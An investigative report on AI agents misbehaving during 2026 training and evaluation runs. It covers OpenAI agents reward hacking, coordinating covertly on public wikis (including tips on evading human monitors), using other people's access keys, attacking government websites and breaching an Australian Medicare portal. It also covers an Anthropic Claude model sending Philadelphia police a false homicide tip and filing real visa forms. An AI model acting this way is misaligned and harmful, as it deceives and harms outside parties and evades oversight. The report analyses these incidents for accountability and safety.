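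The use of GPT-5.6 Sol is a bigger worry for the findings on motive. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may make the agents look better than they were. For example, it could have repeated an agent's description of a theft as research. The model had also taken part in the attack itself. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies from it, but they were not confident they would have caught any.

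METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that they might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames the incident on reward hacking, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. It also searched the records of its past training runs for the origins of these behaviours, which the outside inquiry could not do.

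Over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to their tasks. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied it and received a reward. It briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." Another agent had to set a particular time on a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took full control of the machine to change the time, and received a reward too.

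OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that some learned from this to look for other agents even without the tool. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The research model had plenty of opportunity to learn to communicate this way, because its training began on 11 June, according to Willison, and agents were already leaving messages in Artifactory by then. When its agents set up a new board in July, they may have been repeating what had worked before.

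This explanation is plausible, but the rising rates do not prove that the rewards caused the increase. To show that, OpenAI would need to compare this training run with a similar one in which cheating was not rewarded, and it has not published such a comparison.

OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. It had systems that monitor agents' chains of thought, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but by then OpenAI had studied the incident closely and knew what to look for. In preliminary tests, agents working on ExploitGym were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they had the instructions and software setup that OpenAI uses in its products. This is reassuring about the products customers use, but less so about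 tests that developers run without such protections.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents work, restricted their internet access and began moving riskier agents into more isolated virtual machines. The 26 August post says the company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

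The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI is also changing its training. More of its graders now assess how an agent completed a task, and reward it for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. OpenAI temporarily paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

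## What AI agents did on government websites while looking for answers

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the internet for traces of other AI agents. They found the first clues leading to the government websites on a German wiki. On 4 September 2026 they reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had used public wikis, which any visitor can edit, as a message board. They had reconstructed about 18,000 posts. The agents were working on web-search tasks with a time limit, and many of the answers they needed were in public statistics.

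### The posts on public wikis

Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the main dates. The agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and started posting on DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator took the posts for spam and cleaned them up. The agents were busiest in the week starting 16 June, when they made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began saving copies under names that started with ZZZ. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

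The dataset that the four researchers released is slightly smaller than their total. TechSpot reports that it contains 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages, made by agents using 3,103 names. The number of agents may differ, since one agent could presumably post under several names.

The researchers believe OpenAI meant these agents to read the internet but not to write on it. A weakness in the old software behind DseWiki let them write too. To find the posts, the researchers asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of website might have this weakness, then checked its suggestions.

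The time limit gave the agents a reason to share answers, because an agent could post one and save the others the search. Copying an answer from a wiki is more clearly cheating than most of what the agents did on government websites, because the agent gets its point without doing the search that the task was meant to test. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pages also contained tips on hacking and on hiding from human monitors.

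The agents were almost certainly OpenAI's. About half the accounts had names referring to the company, such as OpenAIResearcher, although anyone can choose a name. The posts also stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the wiki, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Calcalistech reported that the company conceded its disclosure practices "need to expand".

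If the visitors in June were OpenAI staff, someone at the company knew about the posts more than ten weeks before the public did. That person may not have told OpenAI's leaders, who were also slow to learn about the message board that other agents kept on the company's own network. In a letter dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages and asked for a list of every website its agents had used to coordinate.

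### The search for more sites

In the days after the wiki report, volunteers kept finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, identified 18 that agents had used between May and July. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) drew on his investigation and others. The investigators looked for the same usernames and strings of data on different sites. They also traced some activity to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies.

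Reuters judged that this activity did not amount to hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. Within two weeks, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce had found more serious activity in the records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens links for its users and publishes a report on each one. Agents had sent requests through the service to get around limits on their internet access, and its public reports preserved many of those requests.

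*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of these requests. The clearest evidence runs from 6 March to 16 September, with weaker signs from November 2025. In the March case, an agent wanted statistics on drug enforcement in Thailand. When a direct request failed, it tried a service that extracts text from web pages. When that failed too, it built a more elaborate workaround.

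In three cases, agents that could not get data by ordinary means tried to hack the site that held it. The targets were a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the public data service Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that publishes health statistics. None of the attempts appears to have worked. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents on DseWiki, because the targets, tactics and timing match.

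The tasks in all three cases were ordinary look-ups, and nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI had told its agents to hack one computer, and they hacked others as well.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau

On 25 September, two days after Transluce published those findings, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and had accessed Census Bureau data, according to *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), an Associated Press report published by CBS News. Reuters' *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) lists the sites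 as SEC.gov, Investor.gov and Census.gov.

OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, no changes to SEC data or systems, and no evidence of a compromise or vulnerability. OpenAI named only the SEC in these findings, so they may not cover the other agency.

Less is known about what the agents did at the Census Bureau. They read the bureau's public data, and there is no report that they changed any of it. But OpenAI's denial about credentials does not cover the bureau, so it does not rule out that the agents used someone else's login or access key there.

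OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company's review had mostly found "routine research tasks". The spokesperson said the models often went to government websites because they treat these sites as authoritative sources of public information. This plausibly explains why the agents chose those sites, but not what was unexpected about their behaviour there.

In Transluce's next report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had probed sites at the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the SEC, and the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce. They had also probed state agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. Most of this fell short of hacking, but the agents often used sites in ways their owners had not intended and sometimes broke explicit rules on use. Cable and colleagues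 found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

The timing of this activity is relevant to Booth's explanation that the models were maximizing test scores. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review concerned agents' "use of internet access during training and evaluation", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Developers typically score what an agent produces in both settings, so these agents were probably being scored, whether or not they were aware of it.

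### The FBI's crime statistics

AI agents used other people's access keys on a website run by the FBI. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that the agents had searched the web for keys that people had left exposed, then used them to download crime statistics. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that one of the keys came from an obscure page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

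The statistics were public, and almost anyone could have obtained a key. The researchers said the agents had only got around restrictions on automated visitors, not hacked a private FBI database. But each key belonged to someone who had not agreed to share it. DeGraff also linked the agents to a public log at Vanderbilt University, where they had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times. Those requests left the agents' FBI queries and one user's key in the log.

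The same group of agents seems to have worked on other public statistics. Researchers found more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites in which agents coordinated on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. They think the agents were OpenAI's, but a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had given these agents web access.

### The Education Department

A US Department of Education website received by far the most traffic in these cases. On 17 June, during the busiest week on DseWiki, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the Civil Rights Data Collection, which publishes statistics about American schools. They sent the requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request, and the archive recorded them.

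One of the requests was a basic hacking attempt, meant to make the site ignore its normal filters, and it failed. In the 40 seconds before it, the agents had entered a series of odd values where the site expected a state code. Cable and colleagues say the purpose of these values is unclear without the agents' reasoning. An agent might have been testing for a weakness or guessing at a numbering system it did not understand.

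In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) at Asymmetric Security independently checked the archived requests. They confirmed an attempt but could not verify that it had extracted any extra records.

Transluce told the department about the attempt on 25 September. A spokesperson said the department had observed no impact on its services, which does not quite address whether the attempt returned anything it should not have. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) adds that officials found no sign of compromise.

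OpenAI was probably involved, but the public evidence is weaker than for the SEC and the Census Bureau, where the company has confirmed its involvement. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) includes the Education Department among the agencies that OpenAI's agents targeted during testing. More than 10,000 of the archived requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone could have added those letters, but some agents on DseWiki identified themselves similarly, with names such as OAIResearchMar26. The date is also consistent with OpenAI's involvement.

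### A question about school counsellors

The best evidence that a test involved a government website is the information the agents were looking for. Google publishes DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of web-search questions. One question, about the 2017–18 school year, names the Civil Rights Data Collection as the source and asks which of four states (South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia or Virginia) had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

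Answering this takes two figures for each of the four states. The site uses number codes for years, measures and states, and the archived requests include the codes for that school year, for victims of race-based bullying and for all four states. Anyone not working on the question would have little apparent reason to request that combination.

Cable and colleagues add that 99.6% of the tagged requests combined the same three kinds of code: a year, a measure and a state. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tagged requests are only about a twentieth of the total. The figure also seems to count any request that filled in those three fields, whatever the values, since the example Cable and colleagues link to has a different year, a different measure and a state outside the four. But agents that did not know the codes would have had to try wrong ones first, and Cable and colleagues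 saw agents working through the codes in order.

More than 200,000 requests for eight figures is over 25,000 per figure, which is also strange because a single agent would hardly need that many. But developers often have a model attempt the same task many times, especially in reinforcement learning, so many agents may have been working on the same question at once, each starting without knowing the codes.

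If so, the score could have encouraged the hacking attempt. Suppose the scoring procedure gives 1 point for the right state and 0 for anything else, however the agent got its answer. An agent that cannot get the figures would score 0 for honestly reporting that the data was unavailable. If it guesses instead, with a 25% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.25. If it first tries a hack that has a 4% chance of working, and guesses if that fails, its expected score is 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.28. These numbers are invented, but any attempt with some chance of success raises the expected score as long as failure carries no penalty.

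If the developer detected every hacking attempt and imposed a mild penalty of 0.05 points for each, the expected score would fall to 0.23 and the agent would do better to guess.

The match with DeepSearchQA makes this account plausible but does not prove whose agents these were, because the benchmark is public and other developers can run it too. Models from developers other than OpenAI have also behaved this way on government websites. An October entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families that tried to get around registration and bot checks on the US Environmental Protection Agency's website during runs of public benchmarks. The investigation did not establish that any of them succeeded.

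The match also doesn't show whether the agents were being trained or evaluated, or how they were scored. A developer could use the question for either purpose, and might have penalised hacking.

The biggest unknown is the agents' motive. An agent working for a sociologist who wanted the same comparison would need the same eight figures, and might try the same shortcut when the site was difficult to use. The correct answer would both meet the sociologist's need and earn the score, so the requests don't show whether an agent wanted the score or was just determined to finish its task. Only the agents' reasoning could help show which, and OpenAI has not published it for this case.

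It is also debatable whether the hacking attempt was reward hacking. If the task was to find the right state by any means, an agent that got the figures by hacking the database would have completed it, though improperly. If the task was to test skill at web search, the agent would have earned its point without showing that skill. Copying an answer from DseWiki would be a clearer case of reward hacking, because an agent could do it without looking at the source.

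### Library and Archives Canada

The Canadian case involved fewer requests, but a larger share of them were attacks. On 28 May and 9 June, Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. The agents were apparently looking for data on Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests, about 1.4%, were rudimentary attacks, all of which appear to have failed.

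Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, but they see a resemblance to activity from around the same time that they have attributed to the company. In both cases, the agents used the same Portuguese archive, collected obscure information aggressively and probed for security weaknesses. Agents from another developer could have done all this too, as the tests on the Environmental Protection Agency's website suggest.

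Bot Mutiny applies this caution to both the American and the Canadian attempts. Transluce's report includes it in the discussion of the Canadian case, after the evidence about the "oai" tags on the requests to the Education Department. Canadian officials, like American officials, said they had found no sign of compromise.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The most serious known case on a government website took place in Australia on 19 June, two days after the requests to the Education Department. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m., it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

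These details come from documents tabled in parliament in November, which are the basis of Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, gives the date of the break-in as 18 July. This is probably a mistake for 18 June, since it was still 18 June in the United States when the break-in happened.

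The agent obtained public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the exposed material as aggregate data and file names.

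OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, almost three months after the break-in, it emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it for nine days.

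Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public on 24 September, Australian time, and called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable. An inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. He compared the portal's security to a fence that was not very high, and said the concern was that the agent had climbed it without being asked. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

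The question about spending on medicines seems much more likely to have come from a test or training run, given where OpenAI found the record, than from somebody with a commercial reason for asking, as Albanese assumed. Majid and colleagues point to a DseWiki post of 21 June in which an agent asked for exact prescription figures from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI had apparently given similar research tasks to several agents that week. But nobody has matched the Medicare task to a published benchmark, so the evidence about scoring is weaker than in the Education Department case.

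### Whether the agents changed any government data

Booth wrote that models had "meddled" with government data. Many readers will take this to mean that the agents altered something, though the word can also refer to interfering more generally.

| Website | What the agents are known to have done | Who links them to OpenAI | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Read public information | OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI |
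| Census Bureau | Read public data | OpenAI | None reported |
| FBI crime statistics | Read public data with other people's keys | Outside researchers | None reported |
| Education Department | Sent over 200,000 requests, including a failed hacking attempt | Outside researchers and press reports | None reported |
| Library and Archives Canada | Sent 899 requests, including 13 attacks that apparently failed | Nobody with confidence | None reported |
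| Australian Medicare portal | Read public and non-public data | OpenAI | A small test file on the server |

In the American cases, the agents read data, sometimes by improper means. They borrowed keys, broke usage rules, sent huge numbers of requests and tried at least one attack. If "meddled" means changing data, the word is too strong for this, and it is especially misleading about the SEC, where OpenAI looked for changes and found none.

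The word fits the Medicare portal better, and Booth may have had that case in mind. Even there, the only known change is a new file, and nobody has reported that the agent altered the health statistics. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. In the part of its email that Information Age quotes, the company says it found no sign of deleted data but does not mention edits to existing data. The agent could write to the server, since it created a file there, but it may not have been able to change the stored statistics. Claude's submissions to government forms are a separate matter.

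Public records don't reliably show what else may have happened. Transluce's first report described three hacking attempts, all apparently unsuccessful. None targeted the Medicare portal, but Albanese announced the successful break-in there on the day the report came out. Majid and colleagues found that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, and concluded that public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data. OpenAI has much better records of its own agents' actions, and said on 25 September that it expected to notify more organisations as its review continued.

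## The false homicide tip sent to Philadelphia police

The false tip is the easiest of Booth's three cases to identify and seems to have the least to do with test scores. The Philadelphia Police Department received it at 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July 2026, five days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the department asks the public for information about unsolved killings. Al Jazeera called this the first known case of an AI sending a false tip to the authorities, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

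The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was neither new nor especially powerful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes it as small, fast, and particularly good at coding and using a computer. Any model that can fill in a web form could have sent this tip, whereas breaking into Hugging Face took hundreds of agents and several days.

### The task and its rules

Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model apparently had to open a page it had not chosen, think of something a visitor might do there, and do it. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form.

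Anthropic had also given the model five prohibitions, and it is not clear that the tip broke any of them.

| What the model was never to do | Whether the tip broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Log in | No, the form was open to the public |
| Create an account | No |
| Enter personal data | Apparently not, since the model left the name and contact fields empty |
| Make a purchase | No |
| Submit anything destructive | Unclear, because "destructive" has more than one meaning |

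Only the last rule comes close to covering a false tip. In computing, "destructive" usually describes an action that deletes or damages data, which a tip does not do. In the everyday sense, a false sighting in a murder case could be destructive, for example by casting suspicion on an innocent person. The rule also implies that the model could make non-destructive submissions, and Anthropic acknowledged that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

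A ban on submitting any form would have prevented the tip, but it might also have blocked many harmless actions, because search boxes and shopping filters often work as forms too. A narrower rule against giving false information to real people would have covered this case and still let the model use search boxes.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures it disclosed that day, according to a Korean summary of its report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic says it also relies on training and automated filters because users give models ambiguous tasks every day. This is a fair point, since nobody can list every harmful thing a model might do on a randomly chosen page, and most people would know not to invent evidence about a murder without being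 told.

### An invented witness

The model wrote as a member of the public who might know something about the case. Its main claim was "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and it placed the sighting at the time in question, around a street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

An AI model could not have seen anyone on a Philadelphia street, but the tip would look suspicious even to a reader who did not know an AI wrote it. According to Anthropic, the page did not describe a perpetrator, so the person in the sighting could not have matched a description there. The one specific detail, the street, came from the page. The supposed witness also asked for a reply but left no name or contact details.

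A detective might not have recognised the tip as false straight away. The police often know more about a suspect than they publish, and a real witness could have heard a description elsewhere. But the tip gave the police very little to investigate, because it didn't describe anyone and they could not question its author.

Outsiders cannot check the tip against the original page. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, but the police department identified itself and its website in a statement. The department did not disclose which homicide the tip concerned, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic is therefore the only source for the claim that the page had no description, although it had little to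 gain from making this up.

### Why the police did not notice

The tip entered the website's records, but the email alerting the department went to a spam folder. The police say nobody reviewed the tip or forwarded it to the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that would have vetted it.

Officials did not explain why the email went to spam. The empty name and contact fields may have contributed, though the form did not require them, so the department was presumably prepared to receive anonymous tips. Something unrelated to the tip's content may also have triggered the filter.

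A spam filter caught the tip before any human saw it, although the department's statement of 9 October credited its human-review safeguards with limiting the damage. Review by the Real-Time Crime Center might well have caught the tip too. Novaknown points out that nothing on Anthropic's side stopped it.

### How Anthropic found the tip

Anthropic found the tip in its records on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company had been reviewing old transcripts since July. According to Novaknown, Anthropic started with tests of hacking skills and left lower-risk tests, including the one in which the model sent the tip, until last.

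| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the tip | 0 |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the results of a much wider search of its transcripts | 53 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 8 October | Anthropic meets the police | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

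The order of the review made sense, because Claude models had already broken into real companies during hacking tests. But the September search should arguably have found the tip. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that the search found the four break-ins it already knew about and no other cases as severe or worse.

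If the search included the transcript with the tip, the first scan very probably flagged that transcript, because a model working on random webpages leaves many web addresses in its record. Claude would then have either missed the tip or judged it less serious than a break-in. The search may also not have included the transcript, since it covered many of the tests unrelated to hacking but not necessarily all of them.

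A review designed to find break-ins could easily miss this case, because the model used a public form in the ordinary way, without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in the website. To see the problem, a reviewer had to realise that the text the model typed was false and that real police officers would receive it.

Anthropic discovered the tip 19 days after the September report, which could easily have led readers to think the company had found everything important. The report was not necessarily wrong, since Anthropic considers the tip and the other behaviour it disclosed in October significantly less severe than the break-ins.

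### When the police learned of it

The police and Anthropic give slightly different dates for the notification. The department says Anthropic told it on Wednesday 7 October, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the same date, citing Sergeant Eric Gripp. Anthropic writes in a note to its report that it shared its finding on 8 October. Anthropic most likely first contacted the police on 7 October and went through the details at a meeting the next day. The police then found the tip in their records and confirmed that the email was still in the spam folder.

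Either way, Anthropic had known about the tip for more than a week. The company said it had informed the department "as soon as our technical review was complete". Novaknown objects that Anthropic was sure enough on 28 September to shut down the testing process that produced the tip.

The objection is good, because a company needs less certainty to stop its own test than to make a formal report to the police, and Anthropic may have wanted to establish exactly what its model had sent. But a short warning on 28 September would have let the police find the tip in their spam folder and mark it as false without waiting for a finished review.

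The shutdown date also suggests that Anthropic was still using the process, or at least had not retired it, ten weeks after the tip. Any other harmful submissions could have continued during that time.

### The police response

The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, closer to three months. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, so faster reporting could have shortened the delay by at most nine. The larger failure was that Anthropic let a model act on live websites for weeks without promptly checking what it had submitted.

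The department also objected to the content of the tip, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*, 2026). It called on technology companies to prevent their systems from sending false information to the police, and told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards so that its tests would not affect city systems without the city's knowledge.

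There was no sign that anyone had breached the department's computers. The police said this made it no less serious for an AI system to present invented information as coming from someone who knew about a homicide. A tip line depends on the police being able to take strangers seriously, and false tips can use up time that detectives would otherwise spend on real ones. This tip took up no investigative time before October, but a batch of similar messages that reached detectives could have taken up a great deal.

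### How Anthropic explained it

Anthropic said Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. It said further analysis might change its view of this and the other cases.

Anthropic also gave a more general explanation for most of the behaviour in its report. It calls this persistence, meaning that Claude finds a way past whatever rule or barrier stops it from finishing a task, when it should give up. Novaknown applies this explanation to the tip, but it fits badly. Nothing is known to have blocked the model on the police website, and its instructions allowed it to submit forms. It could also have chosen a different task. The comment about example content is much closer to what seems to have happened.

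Training a model to stop when it meets an obstacle would do little to prevent a similar case, since this model met none. It needed to recognise that its answer on the form would reach real people, who would take it as a statement of fact.

Anthropic told the police that it had added another validation step for future tests. It has also said it is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

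### Whether the run had a score

Booth's explanation that the model was maximizing a test score only works if the test had a score, or if the model at least thought it did. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's account of the run in some detail and mentions no score, grade or grader. Anthropic also does not mention a score in its own explanation, which is about the content the task required.

The task also looks unlike a benchmark. Benchmark designers can decide the correct answers in advance, but nobody could have done that here because the model made up its own task on each page. Anthropic could still have scored the run, for example by asking a second AI model whether the first had thought of a realistic task and carried it out.

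The purpose of the run is unclear. The police, relaying Anthropic's account, described an automated testing process, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) likewise calls it a test that involved interacting with randomly selected websites. Anthropic may have been collecting realistic web tasks to use later in training or evaluations. If so, it would have needed the tasks themselves and might have had no reason to score each attempt. But this is a guess based only on the words "example tasks" in the request, and Anthropic may equally have been testing how well the model could use unfamiliar websites.

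The model's reasoning could help explain its motive, but the accounts of the case quote only the text of the tip. There may be no reasoning to quote, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a hybrid reasoning model that can respond with or without writing out a chain of thought, and it is not known which it did here. There is much less evidence about motive than in the Hugging Face case, where investigators read many passages in which agents discussed how to satisfy a judge.

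Even if a grader had given 1 point for any task the model completed, the model could have earned it by summarising the page or counting the cases listed on the site. Sending a false tip would have earned the same point with a greater risk of breaking a rule. An agent that sets its own task can choose an easy one, so it has less reason to look for a forbidden route than an agent stuck on an impossible hacking exercise.

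The argument is weaker if the grader gave higher scores to ambitious tasks, or to tasks that used a page's main feature, which is the tip form on a page that asks for tips. The model might then have earned more points for submitting the form than for writing a summary, and seeking points could have been part of why it submitted the tip.

It would be a stretch to call the tip reward hacking. In its system card, Anthropic reported testing Claude Haiku 4.5 for reward hacking, which it described as finding shortcuts to complete tests. Submitting the tip was not a shortcut, because Anthropic had asked the model to invent a task and perform it, and the model did both, although it should never have chosen that task.

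### A careless answer to a task it had made up

The more likely explanation is carelessness. The model reached a page with a form for submitting information about a killing and inferred that a typical visitor would fill it in. It wrote the sort of thing a witness might write, much as someone testing a website might type an invented address into an order form. It then submitted the form because its instructions didn't prohibit it.

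Several details support this. The text copies the street from the page and is otherwise vague enough to fit almost any killing. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, which suggests that it was trying to follow the rule against entering personal data but missed the much larger problem of sending police a false tip. Someone who wanted the police to believe the story would have had reason to invent a name and telephone number.

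This account does not explain why the model failed to treat the police as real recipients. In the four break-ins that Anthropic reviewed in September, the company had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, so Claude had some reason to think its targets were not real. There is no report that Anthropic said anything similar here. Rules against making purchases and creating accounts should, if anything, have suggested that actions on these pages could have real consequences. The model may have treated the page as practice material anyway, or it may not have considered whether the recipients were real.

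It is also possible that the model knew the police would read a false statement and sent it anyway. Anthropic's use of "appears" does not rule this out. But nobody has suggested what the model would have gained, and a model trying to deceive the police would probably have presented a more convincing witness.

Carelessness is in some ways a more worrying explanation than score-seeking. A developer can change a score that is found to encourage false submissions. But a model that sends invented evidence just because a page has a box for it could also do so while working for an ordinary user, with no test or score involved.

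An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could copy the page, disconnect its form, and run Claude Haiku 4.5 on it repeatedly with the original instructions. In half the runs, they would tell the model that a grader would check whether it had completed a task, and in the other half that nobody would grade its work. More false tips in the graded runs would support Booth's explanation. Similar rates would point to carelessness, or to a habit that does not depend on expecting a grade.

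The experiment might need many runs, because Anthropic has described only one such tip and the behaviour may be rare. If the model sent a false tip in 1 of every 1,000 visits, researchers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, and many more to compare the two groups.

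## Other actions Claude took on real websites

The false homicide tip was one of several incidents in the report Anthropic published on 9 October 2026. In the others, Claude models submitted visa applications to the US State Department, ran commands on a university's server and read data that a state agency normally charges for. Booth may have meant the visa applications when writing that models had meddled with government data.

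### The review behind the report

Anthropic presented the report as part of an effort to tell the public more often how its models behave. It already publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. The cases came from the review of old transcripts that the company began in July. They include actions Claude took during evaluations and during internal use, meaning work that Anthropic's staff gave it.

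The 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched in September also came from reinforcement learning and from subagents, agents started by another agent to handle part of a task. It is unclear how many of the October cases were among them.

Anthropic grouped the October cases by what Claude did: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction on data, or evading limits on its own tool for reading web pages. The company gave examples of each but withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Because Anthropic chose the examples, they show what Claude can do but not how often it does it.

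### The visa applications

An Anthropic model submitted applications for non-immigrant visas, which cover temporary visits such as tourism or study, through a public form on the State Department's website. It submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to a department official cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Axios first reported the story in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), which described the government's response.

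Claude submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its task was probably to fill in a form without sending it. The AP did not know which website it was, but it was almost certainly the State Department's.

Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the applications were incomplete and that the model sent them after practice environments had failed to load. These were presumably copies of websites, where a model can press any button without consequences. If so, the model used the real website when its copy did not work. Cross writes for a small news site, so this detail needs some caution. But it fits Anthropic's general explanation, persistence, much better than the homicide tip does, because in this case something had blocked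 the model.

It is not clear what the model wrote on the forms. An applicant normally has to give a name, a passport number and travel plans. An AI model has none of these, so it must have invented them, copied them from its instructions or left them out.

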